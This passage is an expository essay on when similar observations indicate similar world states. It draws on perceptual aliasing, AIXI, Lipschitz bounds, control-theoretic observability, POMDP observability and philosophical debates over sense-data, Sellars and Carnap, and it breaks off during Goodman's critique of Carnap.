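# What an observation must include for similar observations to indicate similar states of the world

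## What an observation is and how similar ones can mislead

Similarity-based reasoning means using what happened in past situations that looked like a new one to predict what will happen in it or choose what to do. For example, a commuter finds the platform far more crowded than usual at ten past eight. The last three times it was that crowded, the railway had cancelled a train, so she walks to the bus stop without waiting for an announcement.

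The crowd tends to go with a cancelled train, and the cancellation, not the crowd, would make her late. So she infers a similar condition of the world from a similar appearance, and a similar outcome from that condition. The second inference can fail if the railway lays on a replacement this time. The first depends partly on her, because she decides what counts as "looking the same". If she goes by the size of the crowd alone, she will mistake football fans for stranded passengers, but she probably won't if she also notices their scarves and the day of the week.

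The same structure appears in any agent, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a commuter, a rat, a robot or a chess program. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the agent as the learner and decision maker, and calls everything outside it the "environment". The state is how the world is at a given moment, in the respects the agent needs to know about. For the commuter, the state may be only whether the 8.14 train is running. It doesn't include the colour of the station roof, which the commuter doesn't need to know.

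A sensor reading is the physical input to the agent's senses at one moment, before any selection or interpretation, such as the light falling on a retina or a camera chip. The agent's history is everything it has sensed and done so far. *DSSP* (2026), a paper on robot control, writes it as h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each o is what the robot sensed at one step and each a is what it then did.

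An observation is the set of inputs an agent compares with earlier ones when it judges whether two situations are alike. It may leave out much of what reaches the agent's senses, and it may include recent history. The stretch of time it covers is its window. A commuter who looks only at the present crowd has a window of one moment, while one who considers how the crowd has grown over the last ten minutes has a ten-minute window. Technical writing often uses "observation" more narrowly, for whatever arrives at a single time step, which makes it easy to forget that the length of the window is a choice.

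### Two ways for similarity to fail

Aliasing occurs when different states of the world give the same or nearly the same observation. For example, a person with closed eyes sees almost the same darkness in a bedroom as at the edge of a cliff, but a step forward is harmless in the bedroom and would take them over the edge at the cliff. Suppose an agent treats what it sees at each moment as its whole observation and has taken hundreds of harmless steps in the dark bedroom. With its eyes closed at the cliff, it finds that the darkness matches those past observations, so it steps forward and falls.

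Similar states can produce very different observations. If the person opens their eyes in the bedroom, nearly every visual reading changes at once, while the bed, the door and the floor stay where they were. An agent that compares readings will find that the lit room resembles nothing it met with its eyes closed, so it won't use what it learnt in the dark, for instance that the wardrobe stands two steps to the left.

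Aliasing leads the agent to match its situation to the wrong experience. In the lit bedroom, the agent has relevant experience but doesn't recognize the match, so it treats the situation as new. This failure is less dramatic than a fall, but it means the agent has to learn the same room over and over.

Adding inputs to the observation helps distinguish the bedroom from the cliff, but it also gives two visits to the same bedroom more ways to differ. An observation that included everything would almost never match another.

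A real person at the cliff edge is not fooled, because they remember walking there and can feel the wind. People evidently compare far more than the light that reaches their eyes at one instant, but it is not obvious how much more an agent needs.

The term "perceptual aliasing" comes from work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied a simulated robot that moves coloured blocks. The robot has two markers, which work like pointers, and it receives only 20 bits of input, mostly about the blocks they point at. Different arrangements of blocks can produce the same 20 bits if the markers rest on similar parts, and a single arrangement can produce different bits when a marker moves.

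The relation between world and input is many-to-many, since one state of the world can produce several inputs and several states can produce the same input. Whitehead and Ballard used "perceptual aliasing" for both cases. *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning* (Zaval and Gureckis, 2010), a study of human learners, uses the term only for the second. This narrower sense is more useful here because fixing one problem may make the other worse.

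Whitehead and Ballard also used a small example to work out what aliasing does to a learner. Seven places, numbered 0 to 6, lie in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 5,000 and nothing else earns anything, so the best policy is always to move right. The learner can tell all the places apart except 2 and 5, which look the same to it. Place 2 is five moves from the goal and place 5 is only two, so place 5 is worth more. But the learner keeps a single estimate of value for both, which is too high for place 2 and too low for place 5.

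The error then spreads to other places. The learner bases its estimate for each place on the estimate for the next place, slightly discounted for the delay. Place 4 leads to place 5, so its estimate is a little lower than the one that places 2 and 5 share. At place 3, going back to 2 therefore looks better than going forward to 4, and the learner turns back. Confusing places 2 and 5 has made it act wrongly at place 3, which it perceives correctly. Whitehead and Ballard found that a learner that starts with the best policy moves away from it, and that such learners in general oscillate among policies without settling on any.

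*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes an agent that leaves an office to find a printer. The agent may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. Any fixed rule that picks a move from the current appearance alone must pick the same move in both places, and the average number of steps to the printer under such a rule is infinite.

Aliasing is not always harmful, though. *DSSP* points out that states that look the same may also require the same action. Two dark bedrooms are hard to tell apart, but someone who only wants to keep sleeping doesn't need to know which one they are in. So how alike the states behind similar observations must be depends on what the agent is trying to predict or do.

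Robots that have to recognise places run into both failures outside the laboratory. *Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports that different places in a forest look alike because the vegetation is repetitive and landmarks are few, while changes in light, season and foliage make the same place look different from visit to visit. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) describes an indoor test in which a system had to find its position on a map built from an earlier recording of the same building. The weather was cloudy both times, but the window blinds were in different positions, which made the rooms look substantially different. A method that matched images directly to the map repeatedly jumped to the wrong part of it. A second method, which searched only places consistent with where the robot seemed to have just been, stayed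 close to the true position throughout. The test covers only one sequence, chosen because it was ambiguous, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### The observation that comes ready-made

Most formal theories of agents take the definition of an observation as given. The clearest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces AIXI through Alexei, a character playing a video game, who observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller.

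AIXI has the same form. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent considers every program that might be running the environment and keeps those that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far, given the actions taken. It gives each remaining program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a machine that reads the action from one tape and writes the observation and reward on another.

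In this procedure, o can stand for anything, such as an array of pixels, a single bit for light or dark, or a whole day's recordings. The formula only requires a way to tell whether two symbols are the same. AIXI can work with any of these observations because it bases each choice on the entire sequence of past actions, observations and rewards, and has more power to analyse them than any computer. It never needs to judge whether the present situation resembles an earlier one. An agent with limited memory that reasons by similarity does need to make that judgment, and the result can depend on what o includes.

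In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) called extracting the right states from bare observations an art that takes designers significant effort, and set out to automate it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* likewise describes the choice of representation as "more art than science", but concentrates on how to learn once someone has chosen one.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an online essay on how agents might model themselves, breaks the exchange into more parts. It supposes a sharp boundary between agent and environment and describes the traffic across it with four maps:

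- *Observe* goes from the state of the environment to an observation.
- *Orient* goes from the observation to the agent's internal state, and may also depend on what that internal state was before.
- *Decide* goes from the internal state to an action.
- *Execute* goes from the action, and the present state of the environment, to the environment's next state.

The essay explains *observe* as a map from each state of the environment to what a video camera would see in that state. It also notes that humans can get the same observation from different states, which is called aliasing, so the model allows for cases like the cliff and the bedroom. But it takes the set of possible observations as given. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips interacts with the world through a computer, and its possible observations are all the values that a 1080 × 1920 monitor can take. This is a reasonable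 stipulation, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should compare one screenful with the past, or the last hundred screenfuls, or just the headline in one corner.

For some purposes, a theory can simply stipulate what the possible observations are. This is harder to justify for what Demski and Garrabrant call embedded agents, which are parts of the world they act on and have no well-defined input and output channels. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as the world's responses, but it still starts from a given finite set of observations and defines a percept as one of these paired with a reward.

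*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) is an exception, because it derives the perceptions instead of assuming them. Suppose an agent is in a particular state and its environment can be in any of three states. If the first two environment states affect the agent's next state in the same way and the third affects it differently, the agent has two perceptions, one for the first two environment states and one for the third. Counting effects over more than one step can split these perceptions further but never merges them. This method determines which differences in the world affect the agent, but not which of them the agent should use when it compares the present with the past. The agent would do better to ignore many of these differences, such as the exact angle of the morning light.

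### A blinking agent

A very small world in which the probabilities are known exactly can produce both failures. A lamp is either red or green, and at each time step it switches colour with probability 0.05. An agent faces the lamp and wants to know its colour, so the colour is the state. At each step the agent's eyes are open with probability 1/2, independently of the lamp and of whether they were open before. The agent sees the colour correctly when its eyes are open and sees dark when they are closed. The lamp never goes out, so the agent never sees dark with its eyes open.

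Six steps might go like this:

| Step | Lamp | Eyes | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | open | red |
| 2 | red | closed | dark |
| 3 | red | open | red |
| 4 | green | closed | dark |
| 5 | green | open | green |
| 6 | green | closed | dark |

Steps 2 and 4 give the same reading even though the lamp has changed, as with the bedroom and the cliff. Steps 1 and 2 give different readings even though the lamp is the same, as when someone shuts their eyes in a familiar room. An agent that observes only the current reading will wrongly treat step 4 as a repeat of step 2, and step 2 as unrelated to step 1.

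Besides the present reading, the agent can use its memory of what it just saw. At both step 2 and step 4 it had just seen red, and the lamp seldom switches, so it could guess that the lamp is still red. That guess would be right at step 2 but wrong at step 4.

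## State what similarity has to guarantee

No choice of inputs could prevent the blinking agent's wrong guess at step 4, because the lamp can switch while the agent's eyes are shut. So "similar observations indicate similar states" has to mean that the states are close, or probably close, to a degree that someone can work out, not that a match is always right.

### When the observation settles the state

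The simplest case is one where chance plays no part and the observation settles the state completely. A function f then gives the state for every observation, s = f(o). The agent doesn't know f. It has a record of past cases, each pairing an observation with the state that turned out to go with it, and some measure d(o, o′) of the distance between two observations. For its matches to be worth anything, there must be a fixed number L such that, for every pair of observations,

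|f(o) − f(o′)| ≤ L · d(o, o′).

Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity. It means that the state changes by at most L for each unit of change in the observation.

For example, the needle on a car's fuel gauge moves through 90 degrees between empty and full, and each degree represents at most half a litre, so L is 0.5 litres per degree. The driver once filled up with the needle at 30 degrees and calculated from the amount pumped that the tank had held 15 litres. Today the needle is at 34 degrees. If the driver guesses 15 litres again, based on that past case, the guess is off by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 litres.

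For the general proof, let o be the new observation and o_k the nearest past one. The agent predicts f(o_k), the state it recorded with o_k, but the true state is f(o). Its error is |f(o) − f(o_k)|, which by the condition is at most L · d(o, o_k). An agent that knows L can therefore calculate this bound before it acts and reject a match that is too distant. If its records of past states are off by up to e, the bound becomes L · d(o, o_k) + e.

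The bound also determines how much experience the agent needs. To get within one litre, the driver needs a past fill-up within two degrees of today's needle. Each fill-up covers four degrees, so 23 well-spaced ones cover the dial. If the observation consisted of two such dials, and the distance between observations were the larger of the two differences, the driver would need 23 × 23 = 529 past cases. With three dials, the driver would need more than 12,000. Because each extra input multiplies the number of cases needed, it is worth including only if it helps to determine the state.

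A jump in f breaks the guarantee. Suppose the driver only cares whether the engine gets fuel, and the fuel pump starts to draw air once the needle drops below 2 degrees. The state is then 1 above that point and 0 below it. Needle positions of 1.9 and 2.1 degrees differ by 0.2 while their states differ by 1, so L must be at least 5. Positions of 1.99 and 2.01 degrees require an L of at least 50, and no finite L works for every pair because the two positions can be arbitrarily close together. The nearest past case may therefore be only 0.02 degrees away and still have the opposite state.

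The observation still determines the state here, since f exists, and a driver with perfect eyesight who knew the threshold would never go wrong. But inferring the state from a nearby observation can fail. This happens only near the jump, so a past case at 40 degrees is still a good guide to a needle at 35. Jumps often lie where mistakes do the most harm, such as at the edge of a cliff.

With closed eyes, there is no function f, because the observation is the same darkness in the bedroom and at the cliff. Less extreme versions of this problem may be common. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recent observations determine the state in three simulated movement tasks, with a walker, a dog and a humanoid. Errors in predicting the state persisted, especially in the first moments of each run. The paper concludes that exact recovery of the state may be too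 strong an assumption, though it notes that imperfect training could also have caused some of the error.

They propose a softer measure, the decodability error, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely state given the whole history, averaged over time. If the blinking agent last saw the lamp k steps ago, the probability that the lamp is the same colour now is (1 + 0.9^k)/2. Averaging over k gives a decodability error of exactly 1/22, or about 4.5%. For an agent that uses only its present reading, the error is 1/4.

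### When the state shows only over time

A single image of a robot doesn't capture how fast the robot is moving, as Song and colleagues point out, but two images can. Control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, gives conditions under which a series of readings is enough to determine a system's state. Its terms are defined from the system's point of view, so "inputs" are what the agent does to the system and "outputs" are what the agent's sensors read.

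In a linear system, the state x is a list of n numbers that follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where u is the input, and the output is y(t) = Cx(t). The system is observable if no two different starting states produce the same outputs under the same inputs. This is true exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CA^(n−1) has rank n, which means that the outputs together determine all n numbers in the starting state.

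For example, the state of a train on a straight track is its position and speed. If the sensor reads position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1). The first reading gives the position and the second gives the position plus one step's travel, so subtracting the first from the second gives the speed. If the sensor reads only speed, C and CA are both (0, 1), and no number of readings can determine the position, because two trains a kilometre apart moving at the same speed would always give identical readings.

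When a linear system is observable, the state is a function of n successive readings and the inputs between them. This function has a finite L, but L may be huge. If the train's sensor can be off by a centimetre, the speed calculated from two readings taken one second apart can be wrong by 2 centimetres per second, and by 2 metres per second if the readings are a hundredth of a second apart. The train passes the test for observability either way, so the test alone doesn't make similar readings a good sign of similar states.

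Observability can also be more than an agent needs. Suppose the train's state includes the temperature of a cup of tea in the cab, which no sensor reads. Two cups that start 40 degrees apart, with the gap shrinking by a tenth each minute, are less than 2 degrees apart after half an hour. The agent doesn't need to observe the tea's temperature, because the difference disappears on its own. A linear system is detectable if any difference in the parts of the state that the outputs don't reveal shrinks toward zero like this.

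For nonlinear systems the corresponding property goes by the forbidding name of incremental input/output-to-state stability. Take any two runs of the same system, one with states x, inputs u and outputs y, and the other with x′, u′ and y′. In its basic form the property is

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − x′(0)|, t) + ρ_u(largest input difference so far) + ρ_y(largest output difference so far).

In the first term on the right, the function β grows with the gap between the starting states but falls towards zero as time passes, so the starting states matter less and less. The functions ρ_u and ρ_y start at zero and grow with the differences they measure. An agent that has done nearly the same things on two occasions, and sensed nearly the same things in response, can therefore conclude that it has ended up in nearly the same state, provided that both runs were long enough. How long is enough has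 to be decided when choosing the window.

Knüfer and Müller (2020), in *Time-Discounted Incremental Input/Output-to-State Stability*, extend the formula above with terms for sensor noise and for disturbances that act on the system, such as a gust of wind. They also give each difference less weight the longer ago it occurred, and take the largest term instead of adding the terms up. Taking the largest matters little, since the sum of five non-negative numbers is between one and five times the largest. The disturbance terms matter more to an agent that reasons by similarity. It can compare its actions and readings with earlier ones, but not gusts it never sensed, so the guarantee weakens as the unseen disturbances grow.

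The incremental property bounds the gap between the states of two runs. An older property bounds the size of the state in a single run, which amounts to comparing that run with a system at rest at zero. *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems* writes the older bound with the same three kinds of term, one fading, one for outputs and one for inputs. *Integral-Input-Output to State Stability* points out that such a condition only concerns whether the output shows the state settling to zero, and that for nonlinear systems it can't guarantee a full estimate of the state.

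Similarity-based reasoning needs the incremental version because it compares two occasions, and the state need not be zero on either. Suppose a swing door stays where people leave it, and a sensor measures how far it is open but not in which direction. A reading of zero means the door is shut and a small reading means it's nearly shut, so the older property holds. But a door left 30 degrees open inwards gives the same reading forever as one left 30 degrees open outwards, even though the two positions stay 60 degrees apart.

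Knüfer and Müller prove that for linear systems the incremental property is equivalent to detectability. They also prove that without this property there can be no robust state estimator, meaning an algorithm that recovers from a bad starting guess and whose error stays small when disturbances and noise are small. In the proof, they give such an algorithm the outputs of a second, hypothetical run. If the algorithm starts from that run's initial state, it must follow that run exactly. Its guaranteed accuracy in estimating the first run therefore limits the gap between the two runs, which is what the property requires.

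Nobody can check every pair of runs, so control theorists look for a Lyapunov function. Here, that is a measure V(x, x′) of the gap between two states that shrinks at every step, apart from what differences in inputs, outputs and disturbances add to it. Finding one proves the property. *On an integral variant of incremental input/output-to-state stability* (2023) shows that, for a related version of the property and under certain assumptions, a Lyapunov function exists whenever the property holds. So the method can in principle settle whether the property holds, though finding the function may be hard.

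### When readings depend on chance

Bounds that must hold for every pair of runs don't suit the blinking agent. Its eyes might stay shut for fifty steps, and two such runs give the same dark readings even if the lamp behaved differently. These runs are very rare, so it makes sense to use a condition that accounts for probability.

A matrix O can describe the agent's senses, with a column for each state of the lamp and a row for each possible reading:

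| Reading | Lamp red | Lamp green |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/2 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 1/2 |
| dark | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Let b be a belief, here any assignment of probabilities to the possible states. Then Ob lists how probable each reading is under that belief. The distance ‖b − b′‖₁ between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if they agree and 2 if each rules out everything the other allows. The sensor is γ-observable, for a number γ between 0 and 1, if every two beliefs satisfy

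‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁.

Beliefs that are far apart must lead to noticeably different patterns of readings. *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007) introduced this condition, calling γ the "value of observation", to study when an agent with a slightly wrong model of the world can keep track of the state without its errors piling up. The paper puts the condition on the sensors because people can often add or improve sensors, but may be unable to change how the world moves from state to state. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) uses the same condition, which it calls observability, to study when an agent that can't see the state directly can still plan efficiently.

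For the blinking agent, suppose b gives red probability p and b′ gives it probability q. The beliefs differ by |p − q| on red and by the same amount on green, so they are 2|p − q| apart. The chance of seeing red is p/2 under b and q/2 under b′, a difference of |p − q|/2. The chances of seeing green differ by the same amount, and the chance of dark is 1/2 under both. The patterns of readings are therefore |p − q| apart, half the distance between the beliefs, so γ = 1/2. If the agent's eyes stay shut, darkness is certain under every belief, so γ = 0.

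The difference becomes visible over many looks. In a thousand separate occasions on which the lamp is red with probability 0.9, the agent will see red about 450 times, green about 50 times and darkness about 500 times. If the lamp is red with probability 0.1, the counts for red and green swap.

However, a single dark reading carries no information about the colour, because darkness is as likely with a red lamp as with a green one. If the agent gave red a probability of 0.9 before the reading, Bayes' rule gives (0.9 × 1/2) / (0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 0.9 after it. The value γ = 1/2 describes the sensor's whole range of readings, so some of them can still be useless.

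γ also does not determine how well an agent does by matching single readings. Even-Dar and colleagues describe a noisy sensor that shows the true state with probability 1 − ε and otherwise shows a random state. Its γ is 1 − ε. With ε = 1/2 and two colours, γ is 1/2, just as for the blinking agent. This sensor shows the right colour three times in four, but none of its readings is conclusive. Suppose an agent finds one occasion, long ago, with the same reading as now, and assumes that the lamp has the colour it had then. With the noisy sensor, the agent is right when both readings were right or both were wrong, which has probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8. The blinking agent is always right when it sees a colour and right half the time when it sees darkness, so it is right with probability 3/4 overall.

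The condition covers beliefs because comparing states in pairs isn't enough. Golowich and colleagues consider a weaker condition, which requires only that any two states differ in the readings they tend to produce. They show that planning can still be intractable under this condition, assuming a standard conjecture about computational difficulty. Suppose, for example, that there are two lamps, left and right, each red or green, and at every step the agent sees one of them, chosen by a coin toss. Any two of the four arrangements give different patterns of readings. But compare the belief that the lamps match with the belief that they differ, where each belief gives its two arrangements equal probability. Under either belief, the agent sees left red, left green, right red and right green with probability 1/4 each. The beliefs are as far apart as they can be, yet the patterns of readings are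 identical, so γ = 0. If the agent needs to know whether the lamps match, no single reading will help, though two in a row may.

Golowich and colleagues prove that when γ is above zero, the effect of a wrong starting belief fades on average as readings accumulate. This fading lets a sensor with some useless readings support good matches, and it affects how many past readings an observation must include.

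### The converse, and what it buys

The condition discussed so far is that similar observations come from similar states. Its converse is that similar states give similar observations. When the state determines the observation, the converse can be written as d(o, o′) ≤ K · |s − s′| for some fixed number K.

The guarantee lets us rely on a match between observations, while the converse, that similar states give similar observations, ensures that matches occur. A permanently dark sensor satisfies the converse with K = 0, because all states give the same observation, but its matches provide no information about the state. The converse fails for the lit and dark views of one bedroom, and for an observation that includes everything.

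When both conditions hold, an agent that has been in nearly the same state before is sure to have a similar past observation, which limits its prediction error. Suppose the agent was once in a state within δ of its present one. By the converse, its observation then was within Kδ of its observation now, so the nearest past observation is at least that close. By the guarantee, the error of the nearest-case prediction is at most LKδ. The product LK can't be less than 1. It is exactly 1 for an evenly marked fuel gauge where L is half a litre per degree and K is two degrees per litre.

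Some well-studied models satisfy the guarantee but not its converse. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) describes block Markov decision processes, in which no two states can produce the same observation, so γ = 1. But one state may produce a vast number of observations, such as every view of a bedroom in every kind of light, and an agent that looked for near-identical images could spend years in the room without finding a match.

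One version of the converse holds for any sensor. Even-Dar and colleagues note that ‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ can never exceed ‖b − b′‖₁, so similar beliefs always predict similar distributions of readings. This is little help to an agent that compares one reading with another. The blinking agent, for example, can see red at one step and darkness at the next while the lamp stays red.

One remedy is to compare internal states instead of raw readings. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* notes that humans map multiple observations onto the same internal state. If an agent sorted lit and dark views of the bedroom into one internal state called "bedroom", similar states of the world would produce similar internal states even when the readings differed. But to sort the views correctly, the agent would already need to know which observations go together.

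### A world that keeps its rules

The proof of the nearest-case bound used the same function f for the driver's old fill-ups and today's reading. If a mechanic bends the needle in between, the old and new readings follow different functions. The error can then reach L · d(o, o_k) plus the largest difference between the two functions, so even a perfect match may be wrong by as much as that difference. Knüfer and Müller's definition likewise compares two runs of one system with fixed rules. To predict what happens next, an agent also needs similar states to have similar consequences. The commuter relied on this when she inferred from a cancelled train that she would be late.

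In *Why does generalization work?*, Soto (2024) asks how anyone can learn from some cases and apply the lesson to others. The first part of the answer is that regularities connect the cases, and that more regular functions are easier to learn. In one of Soto's examples, a lower Lipschitz constant lets us bound a function's values more tightly at unobserved points.

Soto then asks where the regularities come from. One suggestion is that features of low-level physics, such as locality and symmetry, give rise to simple large-scale patterns. Another is that observers could not exist in a world without such patterns. Soto adds that a quantity like air pressure groups together many arrangements of particles, and which groupings are worth tracking depends on the observer. People are large-scale patterns themselves, so they notice, and care about, patterns expressed in similar terms. For example,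 a person can easily track air pressure, which can kill them, whereas the exact position of one electron is hard to track and very unlikely to affect whether anyone lives or dies. Soto concludes that a universe that looks random to us might be full of patterns for some other kind of observer.

If this is right, we have some reason to expect that what an agent needs to know will tend to show up in what it can sense. But it doesn't always. Carbon monoxide, for example, has no colour or smell, and it kills people in rooms that look and smell just like safe ones. An argument about why regularities exist at all also can't establish that a particular gauge reading still corresponds to a particular amount of fuel.

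Some of the replies to Soto's post dispute that one way of grouping things is as good as another. One commenter imagines a creature for whom "red" covers scattered wavelengths such as 402, 505 and 780 nanometres. The creature would have to measure light very precisely to identify red, and precision takes physical resources. A colour that covers a continuous range can be identified with rougher measurements. In the terms used above, the function from wavelength to the creature's colours would be full of jumps, so the colour at one wavelength would be a poor guide to the colour at nearby wavelengths.

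Another commenter raises the old problem of which regularities to expect to continue. All the cows that someone has seen had four legs and lived in the late twentieth or early twenty-first century. It is reasonable to expect only the four legs of future cows, though past cases support both features equally well. So a long run of successful matches doesn't by itself show which of the matching features the agent should keep trusting.

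*regularity bias in solomonoff transformers and evolution* makes the dependence on fixed rules explicit. It observes that Solomonoff induction (an idealised prediction method that favours short programs, as AIXI does), transformers (a type of neural network) and the human genome all do well in universes whose physical laws stay the same over time. If the strength of gravity instead fluctuated unpredictably every second, an agent could match its observations perfectly and still learn nothing about what would happen when it let go of a cup.

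Soto's post doesn't state outright that similar observations indicate similar states. Soto starts from functions and data points, with the inputs already chosen, and asks why values at some points are a guide to values at others. A further comment comes closer with the uniformity principle, the assumption that future evidence will resemble past evidence. But future evidence can resemble past evidence while the states behind it differ, as happens when someone sits with their eyes shut. Someone may well have stated the premise elsewhere in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how ideal ones would reason, but these discussions don't state it directly.

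What similarity has to guarantee is hard to state, perhaps because what counts as similar depends on how the world works. *Dissolving the Problem of Induction* argues that in many cases physicists could call future observations "similar" to past ones only once they had the equations of relativity, which gave the word a precise meaning. If that holds more widely, an agent will have to revise its idea of similarity as it learns about the world, because it can't settle that idea beforehand.

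## Decide whether the inputs are sense-data, stimulations or experiences

The fuel-gauge example treated the position of the needle as the driver's observation. But light from the dial must first reach the driver's eyes. The driver then has an experience of something thin and white against black, and comes to believe that the needle is at 34 degrees. The needle's position, the light, the experience and the belief could each count as what the driver observed, and one can change without another. At dusk, the light changes even if the needle doesn't move. If someone sticks a photograph of the dial over the glass, the needle can move without affecting the light that reaches the driver.

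Philosophers have argued for over a century about what a perceiver starts with before drawing any conclusions, often calling it "the given". They mostly wanted to know what justifies our beliefs about the world, which is a slightly different question from what an agent should compare with its past. But their candidates for the given are also natural candidates for an observation, and several of the objections to them apply here too.

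### Patches of colour and shape

Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, starts with a table. It looks brown, but parts of it look white where they reflect the light, and the white parts shift when he moves. The table is rectangular, but from almost everywhere it looks as if it has two acute angles and two obtuse ones. Since what he sees changes as he walks about the room and the table doesn't, what he sees can't be the table. He calls the things he is immediately aware of "sense-data", such as a particular brown, a shape or the hardness under his hand. He has to infer the table itself, if there is one, from these sense-data.

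Sense-data appealed to philosophers because they seemed certain. Russell can doubt that there is a table, but not that a certain colour and shape appear to him, even if he is dreaming. H. H. Price made a similar point in 1932 about seeing a tomato, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021) recounts. The observer can doubt that it is a tomato, or any physical object, but can't doubt that there is a bulgy red patch. C. I. Lewis held a similar view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates with an apparent plane that turns out to be Superman. The observer withdraws the claim that there was a plane, but not the claim that there was a blue and red spot in the middle of the visual field.

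Price also argued that we are aware of sense-data even when nothing misleads us. A distant football looks like a flat disc, so what we are aware of can't be its round surface. As we walk towards it, the disc swells continuously into a hemisphere. Price found it implausible that our awareness switches at some point from one kind of object to a quite different kind, so he concluded that we are aware of a sense-datum all along.

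The usual reply is that a ball can look flat without anything flat being there. Roderick Chisholm called it a fallacy to move from "something looks elliptical" to "there is something elliptical that we see". Defenders answer that they have an argument for this step, which is that awareness must have an object and that this object must have the properties it seems to have. The psychologist James Gibson questioned even the appearances, holding that a neighbour's plate at a dinner party looks round and tilted, and that people see an ellipse only through a special effort of attention. Sense-data still have a few advocates, but most philosophers of perception now prefer other accounts.

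Sense-data would be awkward to use as observations even if Russell were right about them. We would be certain only of the sense-data, not of anything about the table. His argument also depends on an unchanging table producing different shapes and colours from every position, so an agent that compared sense-data would find little similarity between the table seen from the door and the same table seen from the window. If Gibson is right, human experience has already removed some of this variation, so comparing experiences would work better than Russell's description suggests.

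Memory is another difficulty, because an agent can compare today's sense-datum with last week's only if it has kept last week's. Quine (1960) argued in *Word and Object* that people cannot recover most past sense-data and mainly remember how they conceived or described things at the time. Someone may remember a red car outside the house but not its exact shade. A camera can store the shade, so this counts against treating sense-data as a person's observations, but not against using raw recordings in general.

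### Why a bare patch justifies nothing

Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), asked how a sense-datum could support a belief in the first place. What people know is always a fact, for instance that a patch is red. A patch isn't a fact, so being aware of one isn't yet knowing anything. If sensing the patch does include knowing that it is red, then sensing requires whatever that knowledge requires. He set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

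- Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- People do have to learn how to know that a thing is of a certain kind.

A philosopher who drops the first claim can no longer treat sensing as knowledge on which other knowledge could rest. Dropping the second separates sense-data from the pains and tickles that a newborn can have, and dropping the third contradicts what most empiricists believe about concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably few sense-datum theorists held all three. Russell explicitly denied the first, since he thought that awareness of a patch involves no judgement about it. He therefore avoids the contradiction, but he still needs to explain how the patch supports the judgement.

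Sellars's second argument bears more directly on similarity. Suppose someone says "This is green" whenever they look at a green thing in normal light. A thermometer responds to temperature just as reliably, but nobody credits it with knowledge. Sellars concludes that the remark expresses knowledge only if such remarks are reliable signs of green things and the speaker knows that they are. On this view, even the simplest observation depends on general knowledge of the form "X is a reliable symptom of Y". McDowell (2019) says in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?* that Sellars's target is the traditional view that experience can yield knowledge without presupposing any other empirical knowledge.

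This looks circular, because people presumably learn from earlier observations that X is a symptom of Y. Sellars answers that the speaker must now know that the word "green" went with green things on many past occasions, but needn't have known it then.

"X is a reliable symptom of Y" is roughly the guarantee of the previous section, with an observation for X and a state for Y. Sellars seems right that no input comes with that guarantee. It is less clear whether the agent itself must know about it. A robot vacuum cleaner can stay off the stairs by backing away when its downward sensor gets no reflection, even if only its designer knows that a missing reflection reliably indicates a drop. But without some record of how its readings have corresponded to real drops, the robot can't detect when the guarantee lapses, for example because dust has covered the sensor. Sellars's answer to the charge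 of circularity suggests that the robot could build this record by storing readings before it knows what they indicate, because they may become evidence later.

### Whole moments linked by similarity

In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), usually known as the *Aufbau*, Rudolf Carnap set out to define all the concepts of science from a very small base. As Friedman explains in *Epistemology in the Aufbau*, this base consists of the conscious experiences of a single person. Each basic element is larger than a patch, since it is everything the person experiences at one moment, sights and sounds together. A moment is the shortest stretch of time the person can notice. Carnap treats these elements as having no parts. A single relation links them. It holds when the person remembers an earlier experience as similar to a later one.

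This is close to similarity-based reasoning with a window of one moment, and Carnap hoped to derive a great deal from it. For example, the person can't pick the red out of a moment, since moments have no parts, but all the moments with red in them should resemble one another. So Carnap's method, in simplified form, collects the largest possible groups of moments in which every two are alike, and uses each group to represent a quality.

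The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) that such a method can go wrong in two ways. In the small examples below, two moments are alike if they share at least one feature. The person knows only which moments are alike, not which features they have.

| Moment | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | red light, hum |
| 2 | red light, hum |
| 3 | red light, cold |
| 4 | cold |

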